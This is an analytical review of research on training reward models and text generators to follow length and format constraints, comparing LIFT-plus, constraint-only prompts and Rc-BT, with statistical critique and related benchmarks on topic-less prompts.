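The four models trained on constraint-only prompts got 1,105 of 1,246 length pairs right, and the four trained on the agreeing set got 1,101.

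The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is 1.8 percentage points for a length accuracy of 88.7% on 312 pairs, and 2.5 points for a quality accuracy of 59% on about 374 pairs. Comparing two runs combines the errors of both, which gives about 2.5 points for length and 3.6 for quality. As a rule of thumb, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference between two runs only if the difference is about twice that size, or 5 points for length and 7 for quality.

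These thresholds are rough. When two models answer the same pairs, they share some chance error that cancels out in the comparison, so the true error of the difference is probably smaller. The quality pairs also come in twos made from the same original, and a length-biased model tends to get one right and one wrong, so its score varies less than the formula predicts. But the formula covers only the choice of test pairs. Retraining the same model with the examples in a different order would also change its score, by an unknown amount.

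None of the four differences between the agreeing and constraint-only sets exceeds 2 points, so each could easily be chance. Averaged over the four models, the difference is 0.3 points with a standard error of about 1.3, if the models' errors are independent. Having the topic in the prompt is therefore unlikely to help by as much as five points on average, though it could still help or hurt by two.

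The reversed set averaged about a point more than the other two sets, but this difference is also too small to conclude anything from, and much of it comes from the 95.2% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The results therefore don't show whether the reversed set teaches adherence best, as might be expected because a model can't fit it by predicting which response people liked.

### Does learning length cost quality?

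Cai and colleagues conclude that the models learn length at the expense of judging content. Their evidence is quality accuracy on the length-balanced pairs, here in percent:

| Reward model built on | Ordinary pairs only | With reversed set | With agreeing set | With constraint-only set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1 | 58.8 | 59.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8 | 60.1 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
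| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.0 | 51.3 | 57.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6 | 60.1 | 56.7 | 58.0 |
| Average | 58.6 | 57.6 | 59.2 | 56.9 |

Six of the twelve accuracies after length training are higher than the model's score with ordinary pairs alone, and six are lower, three of them by less than one point. The twelve average 57.9%, which is 0.7 points below the average without length training.

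Only two changes are larger than 7 points, both in Llama-3.1-8B-Base. Its quality accuracy fell by 7.7 points with the reversed set and by 8.8 with the constraint-only set, which left it close to random guessing. With twelve comparisons, chance alone would produce a change that large about once in every two repeats of the experiment. Both drops are also measured from the same starting run, so if that run scored a few points too high by chance, both would look larger than they are.

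Learning about length does not by itself explain the fall in Llama-3.1-8B-Base's quality accuracy, if that fall is real. With the agreeing set, the model reached almost the same length accuracy as with constraint-only prompts (88.1% against 88.8%), but its quality accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. For the reversed set, the swapped labels are an obvious further cause. For the constraint-only set, the cause might be the missing question, since those examples train the model to compare responses without checking them against a request. But the other three models had the same training and changed by between −0.8 and +2.4 points.

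The main comparison by Cai and colleagues adds a few more runs, labeled "LIFT-plus" with no variant named. Its quality accuracies for these four models are identical to those of the reversed set, so both probably come from the same training. Quality accuracy rose from 54.3% to 59.3% in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 59.3% to 54.0% in the instruction-tuned version.

A repetition with HH-RLHF, a preference dataset released by Anthropic, supports the claim somewhat better. LIFT-plus training on it lowered quality accuracy in all three models tested, by 0.6, 5.1 and 4.8 points. The 4.8-point drop was in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had gained 4.5 points with the OpenAssistant data. The average drop of 3.5 points is about one and a half standard errors, so a real loss of accuracy is plausible here but far from established.

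A clearer negative result concerns length bias, a model's general preference for long responses, which lowers quality accuracy. Cai and colleagues had hoped that teaching a model to follow explicit limits would give it a proper sense of length and so weaken this bias, which should have raised quality accuracy. Length accuracy rose by more than 30 points in every model, but quality accuracy did not change on average. Learning when a limit calls for a short response apparently did not help when there was no limit.

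### The training curves

The other evidence that learning length can reduce quality accuracy comes from measurements during training. Cai and colleagues plotted length accuracy and quality accuracy step by step for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Length accuracy rose quickly, while quality accuracy rose much more slowly, began to decline once length accuracy had peaked, and then levelled off. They read this as the model learning length first and then neglecting content.

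Both plots show training on the reversed set, where a loss of quality is most expected. They give no evidence about how quality changes when a model trains on constraint-only prompts.

Even with the reversed set, the decline did not leave the models clearly worse than ordinary training did. Both ended at a quality accuracy of 60.1%, which is 0.6 points below the score with ordinary pairs alone for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and 4.5 points above it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The plots don't include a matching curve for ordinary training, which is needed because a reward model trained for several passes over a small dataset may well peak and decline without any length limits in the data.

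Such a comparison exists for one other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its curves are strange. For about 60 steps, training on LIFT-plus went as Cai and colleagues expected, with length accuracy rising and quality accuracy below that of the ordinary model. Then length accuracy suddenly dropped and quality accuracy climbed. The model finished with 67.6% on length, well below every post-training figure in the first table. On quality it reached 68.9%, compared with 58.0% for ordinary training.

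A reversal of the trade-off would not fully explain this, although the timing fits. A model that merely stopped responding to limits should have returned to about 58%, but this one finished almost 11 points higher, a gap too large to attribute to the choice of test pairs. Cai and colleagues call the result unreasonable and suspect that it has to do with this particular model. It may also be an accident of a single run, since the base version of the same model behaved normally (87.8% on length, 60.3% on quality).

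### "Less" and "more" without the number

The models may have achieved their high length accuracies by choosing the shorter response for "less" and the longer one for "more", without learning to follow a limit. This shortcut works on every training example and every length test. This explanation is an interpretation of the experiment's design, not a finding by Cai and colleagues.

Two scoring rules make the difference precise. Write q(y) for the quality of response y. A model that follows the limit might score

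r(x, y) = q(y) − c · v(x, y),

where v is 1 if y breaks the limit in prompt x and 0 if it doesn't, and c is a large penalty. A model that uses the shortcut might instead score

r(x, y) = q(y) + k · s(x) · length(y),

where s is +1 if the prompt contains "more" and −1 if it contains "less", and k sets how strongly length counts. N appears in the first rule, inside v, but nowhere in the second.

Suppose the 120-word explanation of photosynthesis is better than the 40-word one. Under "80 words or less", both rules choose the 40-word explanation. Under "200 words or less", both explanations comply, so the first rule compares their quality and chooses the longer one, while the shortcut still chooses the shorter one. The same happens under "20 words or less", which both explanations break.

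The loose limits in LIFT-plus would have discouraged the shortcut, because a model using it would get many of those examples wrong. Cai and colleagues left those examples out of this experiment, which removed the part of the data that penalizes ignoring N.

The shortcut should also be very easy to learn. Ordinary training already produces a model whose scores rise with length, so the model only has to learn to reverse this tendency when the prompt contains "less". That would fit the quick rise of length accuracy in the training curves, although a real understanding of limits might be quick to learn too. It would also explain why the topic made no difference, because if the whole rule depends on one word at the start of the prompt, it matters little whether a question about photosynthesis or the phrase "empty prompt" follows. A constraint that the model had to check more carefully might be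 harder or easier to learn without a topic, and this experiment can't show which.

The models got about 11% of the pairs wrong, so they did not apply either rule perfectly. These mistakes could help to tell the rules apart. A model that uses the shortcut should make the most mistakes when the two responses have similar lengths, because other features of the responses then outweigh the small difference. A model that compares each length with N should make the most mistakes when one length is close to N, even if the other is far away.

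Text generators trained on similar data give some indirect support to the objection. Cai and colleagues applied DPO with LIFT-plus data to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then gave it prompts with word limits that averaged 180. It answered in about 35 words and complied every time, so it seems to have learned "write something short" instead of "stay under N". This support is indirect because the model is a generator, not a reward model, and its training prompts contained real questions. A direct test would vary N while keeping the responses fixed. Cai and colleagues did this for reward models trained on LIFT-plus, but not for one trained on constraint-only prompts.

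Rewording the limit would be an easier check. Training and testing used the same two sentences, ending in "or less" and "or more". The phrase "no more than 80 words" sets a maximum but contains the word "more", so a model that had only learned to react to that word would choose the longer response. Testing with "at most" and "at least" would show whether the preference holds without "less" or "more".

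### Larger models, repeated runs and other constraints

The largest model in the constraint-only experiment has 8 billion parameters. A summary of the ICLR 2026 version by Cai and colleagues lists two larger models, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in the main comparison of training methods, but that comparison has no constraint-only set. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a quality accuracy of 65.6% with ordinary training, higher than any of the smaller models. A model that starts out better at judging content might lose more of that ability from length training, or it might be better at separating content quality from length.

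Cai and colleagues keep the conclusion about quality in the conference version, writing on their poster that learning length instructions "often leads to overfitting to length at the expense of semantic quality". Quality fell in six of the twelve cases, so "often" is fair, but it rose in the other six.

Repeated runs would help answer that question more than a larger model would. Cai and colleagues report one score for each model and training set, so we can't tell whether the fall in Llama-3.1-8B-Base would happen again. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a few thousand pairs takes little compute, and five runs on each set would show how much the scores vary between runs.

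The experiment also emptied prompts in only one way. The choice of placeholder probably matters less here than it did for GPT-3, since a reward model can learn during training to ignore any phrase that is always the same. A stricter control would put a random, unrelated question after the limit in each example. The prompt would then look normal, but the question still wouldn't help the model choose between the responses.

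Another gap is that the models trained on constraint-only prompts never had to rank a good answer that breaks the limit against a worse one that keeps to it, either in training or in the length test. An emptied version of the reversed set would provide the missing training data, and a matching test could use the existing human preferences.

Cai and colleagues report one related result for constraints other than length. They trained reward models on multiple-choice questions with formatting requirements, using the same method as for the length limits but keeping the questions. Accuracy at picking the correct answer fell in all three models, from 76.3% to 75.4%, from 82.4% to 78.3% and from 79.4% to 79.0%. Two of these drops are less than one percentage point, and without a comparison version that leaves the questions empty, we can't tell whether the questions played any part.

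With an empty prompt, a constraint such as "include the word 'river'" would be a better test than a length constraint. The required word can change with every example, and a general preference for long or short responses would not help. To find the response that complies, the reward model would have to check each response for the word given in the prompt.

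## Can a reward model learn a constraint without neglecting the content?

Apparently it can, at least when the constraint is a length limit and the reward model is small. Cai and colleagues found that adding limits to ordinary preference pairs barely changed quality accuracy. When they then trained six reward models on a different kind of pair, all six learned to follow length limits and picked the better answer more often.

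The method is response-conditioned Bradley-Terry training, or Rc-BT. An Rc-BT pair has one response and two prompts, whereas an ordinary preference pair has one prompt and two responses. The two prompts are identical except that one includes a length limit. Rc-BT keeps the content and the response the same on both sides of the comparison, rather than removing the content, so only the limit can explain a difference in score.

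### Two prompts for one response

Suppose a response to the photosynthesis question is 120 words long. If people chose it, Rc-BT creates a broken-limit pair by adding a limit that the response breaks, such as "80 words or less", and trains the model to score the response higher with the plain question than with the limit. If people rejected it, Rc-BT creates a met-limit pair by adding a limit that the response meets, such as "150 words or less", and trains the model to score the response higher with the limit than without.

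The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with two prompts in place of two responses:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x_broken, y₁)) − λ · log σ(r(x_met, y₂) − r(x, y₂)).

Here x is the plain prompt, y₁ is the response people chose, y₂ is the one they rejected, and the weight λ is usually 1. Training averages this loss over all the pairs and also includes the ordinary preference pairs.

Suppose the model gives the chosen 120-word explanation a score of 3, both with and without "80 words or less" in the prompt. The gap between the two scores is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the score under the limit to 1, the gap becomes 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. Part of the original 3 may be a bonus for length, but the response is the same under both prompts, so the bonus cancels, as does any other part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt. The model also can't fit these pairs by using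 the word "less" alone, because "less" should lower the score when the response breaks the limit and raise it when the response meets the limit.

It is less obvious why meeting a limit should raise a response's score, since the response answers the plain question just as well. Cai and colleagues reason that a response deserves more credit for satisfying both the question and the limit. This bonus is probably harmless, because a reward model mostly has to rank responses to the same prompt, and every response that complies would get it.

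A program can build all of these pairs by counting words. Cai and colleagues point out on their poster that no other language model has to write anything.

### Results on quality and length

With ordinary training, the six models had a quality accuracy of 54% to 61% on the length-balanced pairs. With Rc-BT, they reached about 70% to 73%. For example, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct went from 60.8% to 71.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 59.3% to 73.1%. Every model gained at least ten points, which is more than the choice of test pairs is likely to explain.

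With Rc-BT, length accuracy rose from about half to between 85% and 93%. Rc-BT's advantage over LIFT-plus is in quality, since their length accuracy is about the same, averaging 88.8% and 88.2% across the six models. Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows a difference in length accuracy that is hard to attribute to chance (92.3% with Rc-BT against 84.0% with LIFT-plus).

Cai and colleagues also trained two of the models on growing shares of the Rc-BT pairs. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct gained 3.7 of its 10.7 points from the first tenth, and both models reached a little over 60% of their full gain with 40% of the pairs. Quality accuracy rose at all twenty steps, sometimes by less than half a point. Separate training runs scored on a few hundred pairs would normally be noisier than this, so the exact shape of the curve deserves little weight.

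The gains were smaller when the training data came from HH-RLHF. Quality accuracy rose by 2.6, 2.9 and 6.1 points in the three models tested, an average of 3.8, which is a little under two standard errors. The test questions still came from OpenAssistant, so these models were also tested on a different domain from the one they were trained on. The two larger models in the summary of the conference version by Cai and colleagues gained more. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rose by 16 points to 81.7%, and Gemma-2-9B-it by 10 points to 63.6%.

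### Why quality might improve

Cai and colleagues credit the model's explicit understanding of length. But LIFT-plus also taught length limits and didn't raise quality accuracy on average, so learning the limits can't be enough by itself.

Another possible cause is how Rc-BT assigns limits. Responses that people chose always break the limit, and responses that they rejected always meet it. Training on a broken-limit pair therefore raises the score of a preferred response under the plain question, and training on a met-limit pair lowers the score of a rejected one. Both changes widen the gap that the model already learns from the ordinary pairs. In effect, the new pairs repeat the human labels in a form where length bias doesn't help the model.

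This is an inference from the design, and Cai and colleagues did not test it. A useful control would assign the limits the other way round, so that chosen responses meet them and rejected responses break them. Those pairs would teach the same limits while conflicting with the human labels. If quality still rose, the explanation based on understanding length would look much stronger.

The same design lets a model fit every Rc-BT pair with a shortcut. Whenever a limit is present, the model could lower its score for a good response and raise it for a poor one, regardless of what the limit is. The models must have learned more than that, because the length test compares two versions of the same answer, and the version that complied still scored higher at least about 85% of the time.

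Reward models can also get better at judging quality without learning to follow limits. ODIN, an earlier method, adds terms to the training loss to separate length from quality. With it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 70.5% accuracy on quality, close to its 72.1% with Rc-BT, but its length accuracy was exactly 50%, against 80.1% with Rc-BT. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, vary the responses instead of the prompts, generating pairs meant to separate content quality from wordiness. Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models appear to overcorrect for length, which is a reason to prefer a method that still lets the model favour a long answer when the prompt calls for one.

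### Reacting to the mere presence of a limit

Rc-BT needs both met-limit and broken-limit pairs. When Cai and colleagues left out the met-limit pairs, every length limit in the training data went with a lower score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then learned to score responses lower whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the response met it. Leaving out the broken-limit pairs produced a similar bias, presumably in the opposite direction.

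Ordinary preference pairs don't have this weakness, and neither do constraint-only pairs. Both responses in a pair come with the same limit, so its presence can't favour either one.

With only one kind of pair, quality accuracy fell back to roughly the level of ordinary training, and length accuracy was between 33% and 46%. Cai and colleagues describe the length accuracy as around 50%, but 33% is about six standard errors below that. A model that only shifted every score by the same amount would be right about half the time, because the shift cancels when two responses share a prompt. A model that prefers the response that breaks the limit in two thirds of pairs must be responding to the limit, but in the wrong direction, and the experiment doesn't show why.

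Cai and colleagues then added the met-limit pairs back in steps of 10%, keeping the rest of the data fixed. Length accuracy rose quickly until the data included about 30% of these pairs, then more slowly. Quality accuracy improved gradually.

### Moving the limit past both responses

A model can pass the length test without using the number in the limit. Cai and colleagues checked for this by taking the held-out pairs in which the chosen response was shorter and giving each pair eight "or less" limits, ranging from 20 words below the shorter response to 20 words above the longer one.

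For a chosen response of 60 words and a rejected one of 120, the limits would be 40, 50, 60, 80, 100, 120, 130 and 140. Suppose the chosen response is better by 1 point and breaking a limit costs 5. The ideal gap between the two scores is then:

| Limit in words | Responses that comply | Ideal gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or 50 | neither | 1 |
| 60, 80 or 100 | the 60-word one | 6 |
| 120, 130 or 140 | both | 1 |

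The gap should rise once the shorter response complies and return to its starting value once both responses comply. Cai and colleagues plotted the average gap for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it rose and then fell with both Rc-BT and LIFT-plus training. With Rc-BT, it returned to roughly its starting value and stayed nearly flat at both ends. With LIFT-plus, it settled at a different value, which Cai and colleagues take as a sign that the model overfits to the length instruction and neglects the question.

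The LIFT-plus result is partly reassuring because the models used the number to some extent. All eight prompts contain the word "less", so a model that reacted only to that word would have shown the same gap for all of them. However, nobody has run the test on a model trained on constraint-only prompts.

The ideal curve also depends on the assumption that exceeding a limit slightly is as bad as exceeding it by a lot. Under a 40-word limit, a 60-word response is 20 words over and a 120-word response is 80 words over, so a sensible judge might well mark the longer one down further. If so, the gap should differ between the two ends of the curve, and it isn't clear that it should return to its starting value. The sweep covers only maximum lengths and only pairs in which the better response is shorter, about 150 pairs at most.

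### Text generators trained on the same data

The difference between the two kinds of training is much larger in models that write text. Cai and colleagues adapted DPO to Rc-BT pairs and called the result Rc-DPO. Comparing two prompts for one response calls for the probability of a prompt given a response, which a language model doesn't provide directly. Bayes' rule replaces it with the probability π(x, y) of the prompt and response together, and the leftover terms cancel because the response is the same on both sides. The score becomes

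β · log(π(x, y) / π_ref(x, y)),

where π_ref is the frozen reference copy and β is a constant. One side effect is that π(x, y) includes the probability of the prompt's own text. Training could therefore lower the loss a little by making some prompts more or less likely, without changing any answers.

The generators answered the 802 AlpacaEval prompts, each of which set a maximum length for the answer. These limits averaged 180 words. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the same model before preference training. The win ratio is the share of answers that GPT-4o judged better, so ties don't count as wins.

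| Starting model | Training | Limits met | Average words | Win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LIFT-plus | 86.78% | 106.9 | 1.37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Rc-DPO | 82.04% | 177.4 | 44.14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LIFT-plus | 100% | 23.6 | 2.99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rc-DPO | 100% | 108.2 | 50.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | LIFT-plus | 98.75% | 6.62 | 0.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | Rc-DPO | 94.51% | 118.5 | 64.96% |
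| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LIFT-plus | 100% | 35.0 | 1.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Rc-DPO | 100% | 89.8 | 64.71% |

After LIFT-plus training, Llama-3.1-8B-Base met nearly every length limit with answers of about seven words, and won two of 802 comparisons. By adherence alone, it looks better than the Rc-DPO version, which met 94.51% of the limits with useful answers. With ordinary DPO and no limits in the training data, the same model wrote 424 words on average, met 13.6% of the limits and won 35.4% of its comparisons.

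Cai and colleagues call this collapse "short bias", but the models did not give short responses under every instruction. When a second version of the test kept the same prompts and numbers but replaced "or less" with "or more", Llama-3.1-8B-Base's responses went from 6.6 words to 664. Its win ratio was 9.7%, compared with 45.6% with Rc-DPO. Minimum lengths are a poor test of adherence, though, because even ordinary DPO met 84% to nearly 100% of them just by writing long responses.

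The damage seems to extend to prompts without a length limit, where the two Qwen models trained on LIFT-plus had win ratios 13.7 and 18.9 points below those of their Rc-DPO versions. GPT-4o was instructed to value conciseness, so part of Rc-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO may come from shorter answers. Shorter answers can't explain Rc-DPO's lead over LIFT-plus on prompts with a maximum length, because the LIFT-plus answers were shorter there.

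These results don't test constraint-only training. The generators neglected the content even though their LIFT-plus training data had real questions in the prompts. A generator trained without the questions might do even worse, but Cai and colleagues emptied prompts only for reward models.

Training on length limits also does not inevitably cause the collapse. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives an example from a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model trained with the original LIFT (2024) data. Asked for help with handwriting, the model wrote 12 words for a limit of 20, 31 for a limit of 40 and 70 for a limit of 80. This is only one prompt, but its answers clearly got longer as the limit rose. Zhang and colleagues rewarded generators directly for reaching the requested length, which improved length scores on a benchmark of long documents with no significant change in writing quality.

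### A trial with format

Cai and colleagues present length as a test bed for Rc-BT and expect the method to extend to other instructions. Their only trial beyond length is the multiple-choice test, in which adding format requirements to ordinary pairs lowered accuracy. The correct option was the chosen response, and a random wrong option was the rejected one. To balance the test, a program applied a random format to the correct option in one copy of each pair and to the wrong option in the other. A model that scored options on format alone would get one of the two copies right.

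With Rc-BT, accuracy instead rose by about 3 points to 79.2% for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, 7 points to 89.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5 points to 84.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains show that format influenced the models' judgments less. Cai and colleagues report no equivalent of length accuracy for format, so it is unclear whether the models learned to prefer the format that a prompt requires.

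Li et al. (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, report reducing biases towards length, format and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with a method that targets those biases directly. But a reward model that no longer gives bullet points higher scores in general may still fail to reward them when a prompt asks for them.

### Preferences stated in ordinary prompts

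All of these length limits were worded as one of two fixed sentences. People often indicate the form they want less directly, by describing who the answer is for. *RMGAP*, from May 2026, tests 24 reward models on such prompts, with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.

In 70% of pairwise comparisons, the best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, preferred the response that the prompt was written to suit. When models had to pick that response out of all four, the best result was 49.3%, while a model that ignored the prompt would get at most 25%. Length is part of what the models have to judge, since the tersest responses average 528 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the most verbose 1,117. But *RMGAP* gives no separate result for conciseness, so these scores can't be compared with length accuracy.

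Each prompt also has two paraphrases. The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model prompted to rank the responses, was about as accurate but gave the same order only 16% of the time. A model that ranks responses by what the prompt requires should keep the same order when the wording changes, although a model that ignored the prompt would also do so.

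Language models wrote all the responses and matching prompts, and people checked a random 20% of the sets. A prompt written to suit one response may suit another nearly as well, so some of the apparent errors are probably reasonable choices.

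## What do language models write when given a constraint and no topic?

Chat models often reply with a question about what the user wants, and otherwise they pick a subject themselves. Unlike a reward model, a text generator has to supply the missing content, so an emptied prompt tests both how it handles the constraint and what it does without a topic.

Few researchers have given a language model a constraint and nothing else. Most of the evidence comes from prompts with neither a topic nor a constraint, and from requests for a set amount of text on any subject.

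### Default content

Default content is what a model writes about when the prompt names no topic. Kwon and Zou studied it in sixteen open models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They gave each model topic-neutral openings with no constraint attached and collected 16,000 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens from each. GPT-OSS-120B then labeled each of the 256,000 outputs with a broad subject, such as mathematics, and a narrower one, such as topology.

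The outputs covered more than a hundred subjects, but their frequency varied by model family. Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's output and mathematics another 24.6%. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek wrote religious text 4.6% of the time, while GPT-OSS almost never did. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, perhaps because its training data contained many of them.

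One of the sixteen models labelled the outputs, which could have skewed the results. To check, Kwon and Zou had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel about 33,000 of them. Claude agreed with the original broad label 75% of the time and Gemini 72%, and the main disagreements were between neighbouring subjects such as medicine and biology. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of GPT-OSS's output whichever model did the labelling.

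The openings had some influence on the topic. Phrases like "This paper discusses" led to more medicine and biology, while "Actually," and bare punctuation led to more mathematics and programming. A constraint probably has a similar effect. For example, "Use 80 words or less" sounds like part of a school assignment, so a model may well write something to match.

In 6.8% of outputs, a phrase of at least ten characters appeared five or more times in a row, and nearly all of these outputs kept repeating until the token limit. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. Such an output would break almost any maximum length and satisfy almost any minimum, but neither result would be evidence about whether the model follows constraints.

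These models were continuing text without a chat template, and the template narrows what they write. When asked for a metaphor about time, fourteen models using their templates mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. Without the templates, they also compared it to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured how much 76 chat models write in reply to nearly blank messages. The 60 messages included rows of dots, emoji and the single word "help". They compared the length of each reply with that of a minimal one, such as "Could you clarify your question?" The median excess was 18 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 217.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, 272.5 for GPT-5 and 1,199.5 for GLM-4.5.

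Some models treated the message itself as the topic. When given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. A length limit also contains a number, so a model given "80 words or less" could conceivably write about 80 in the same way.

When a prompt has no topic, the model chooses one, and its default content has a usual length and format. GPT-OSS tends to write code and equations, where it isn't obvious what counts as a word. Qwen's exam questions include answer options, which could break a ban on lists. If two models score differently on the same constraint-only prompt, the cause may be what they chose to write about.

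### Constraints that a contentless answer satisfies

Suppose the whole prompt is a constraint, and the model replies "What would you like me to write about?" That is a sensible reply of eight words. Whether it counts as adherence depends entirely on the constraint:

| Constraint | Does the eight-word question satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| 80 words or less | yes |
| no commas | yes |
| at most two paragraphs | yes |
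| exactly 80 words | no |
| 80 words or more | no |
| include the word "river" | no |
| at least three bullet points | no |

The first three constraints are upper limits and bans, so even a blank response would satisfy them. Minimum lengths, exact counts and required elements can only be met by writing something.

A response can meet a constraint without having any meaningful content. The word "river" written 80 times satisfies "exactly 80 words", "80 words or more" and "include the word 'river'", so a program that checks only the constraint would give it full marks.

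A fairer measure would subtract how often the model satisfies the constraint without being given it:

effect = P(response complies | constraint stated) − P(response complies | constraint not stated).

The reply lengths that Borisov and colleagues report give a rough idea of how often models would keep to "80 words or less" without seeing the instruction. At about six characters a word, 80 words is 480 characters, and about 70 of the 76 models had a median reply shorter than that. These models would keep to the limit at least half the time anyway, so high adherence would be weak evidence that they had followed the instruction.

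Most of these models would usually write fewer than 80 words by default, so a longer response to "80 words or more" would be better evidence that the constraint had an effect. But a user who sends only a length limit has probably forgotten to include the question, and the most useful reply is to ask for it. A test that marks this reply as a failure because it is too short penalizes good behaviour.

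### Exact lengths on any subject

Asking for an exact length avoids most of these problems, because neither a short question nor a model's usual output is likely to be exactly the right length by chance. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) tested targets from 1 to 1,000 words and left the topic open to isolate "pure length compliance". Their prompts still asked the model to write a passage, so they were not quite constraint-only, but of the tests on generators, this is the closest to the reward-model experiments.

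They also asked for answers of an exact length to the MT-Bench questions, which have topics. The table gives the share of responses with exactly the right number of words and the average error as a percentage of the target.

| Model | Exact, no topic | Exact, with topic | Error, no topic | Error, with topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 46.9% | 4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 9.7% | 24% | 6.3% |
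| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 7.4% | 59% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 147% | 9.2% |

All four models did worse without a topic, but the target lengths also differed, averaging about 500 words without a topic and, going by the reported errors, perhaps 160 with one. Longer targets are harder to hit exactly, so the table can't show that removing the topic made the task harder.

Xie and Lee's results on *LIFEBench*, where the tasks have topics but some targets are far longer, are also inconclusive. GPT-4.1 missed the target length by 22% there, about the same as without a topic. Qwen3-8B missed it by 27% there and by 162% without a topic.

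An average error above 100% means that some responses were more than twice the target length, since a response can fall short by at most 100%. Very short targets probably account for part of this, because a 30-word reply to a 5-word target has an error of 500%. But DeepSeek-V3 was also off by an average of 618 words, more than the average target, so some of its responses must have been far too long in absolute terms.

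Xie and Lee then changed the prompt so that the model printed a number before each word, counting down to zero. GPT-4.1's exact-match rate rose from 1.9% to 94.2%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.7% to 86.8%. The prompt set no topic that could interfere, so a model that hits the target once it prints the count was probably miscounting before. The countdown prompt also included a page of rules that repeated the target, so some of the gain may come from emphasis.

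The method didn't help every model. o4-mini's average error rose from 4% to 48% because it sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers. GPT-4.1-nano's results are identical under both prompts to a hundredth of a word, which looks like a copying error.

*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an older benchmark, also covers constraints other than length. It has 2,080 instructions of 13 kinds, such as "generate a sentence with exactly 82 characters". None states a topic, but five of the kinds require particular words or sentences, which can suggest one. For example, a sentence that has to include "soft" and "beach" is likely to be about the seaside. Yao, Chen and colleagues took the numbers and words from real texts so that every instruction had at least one natural solution.

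GPT-4, the best model in July 2023, satisfied 50.9% of the constraints on average. It always began sentences with a given word when asked to, but ended them with one only 40% to 60% of the time. Exact counts were much harder to meet than upper or lower bounds. Current models would surely score higher, but it makes sense that endings are harder than beginnings for a model that writes from left to right, because it has to plan ahead to end on a given word.

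### Shortening the prompt step by step

Another approach is to remove the content gradually. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, asked nine models to explain eight concepts, including photosynthesis and impressionism, in exactly 35 words. The prompts came in five lengths, from about 135 words down to about 2, and GPT-5.1 wrote the shorter versions by cutting context and examples.

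Three language models scored every response from 0 to 10 for constraint compliance. A response of exactly 35 words earned a 10, one that was off by up to three words earned an 8 or 9, and one that was off by more than 15 earned a 3 or less. The models scored semantic accuracy, meaning whether the explanation was right, on a separate scale.

Compliance averaged 8.12 with 2-word prompts, 6.54 with 27-word prompts and 8.03 with 135-word prompts, and 70 of the 72 combinations of model and concept showed the same U-shaped pattern. Accuracy rose slightly but steadily with longer prompts. Baxi's explanation is that models answer very short prompts briefly and long prompts state the limit clearly, but with medium prompts models overlook the limit and explain at length to be helpful.

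The high scores for the shortest prompts, on the left side of the U, are hard to interpret. A two-word prompt can name a concept but has no room for "in exactly 35 words". If the limit appeared nowhere else, the models couldn't have been following it, and the high score only means that their usual answer was about the right length. The limit may instead have been in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message, but Baxi mentions putting it there only for a follow-up experiment. Either way, shortening the prompt removes the topic last, so even the shortest prompts are closer to testing a topic alone than a constraint alone.

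That follow-up used the 27-word prompts and removed phrases like "comprehensive" and "helpful" from the system prompt. Average compliance, this time on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.08–0.29, depending on the model, to 0.95–1.00. It's not very surprising that models write less when they aren't asked to be comprehensive. Baxi calls this an ablation of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it changed only the instructions, not the models' training.

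The numbers are also inconsistent. Compliance with 27-word prompts is 6.54 out of 10 in the main results, but averages about 0.18 out of 1 in the follow-up's baseline. The two lists of nine models share only o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini. One 24-word response is described as near-perfect, although it would score 4 or 5 under the scoring rules.

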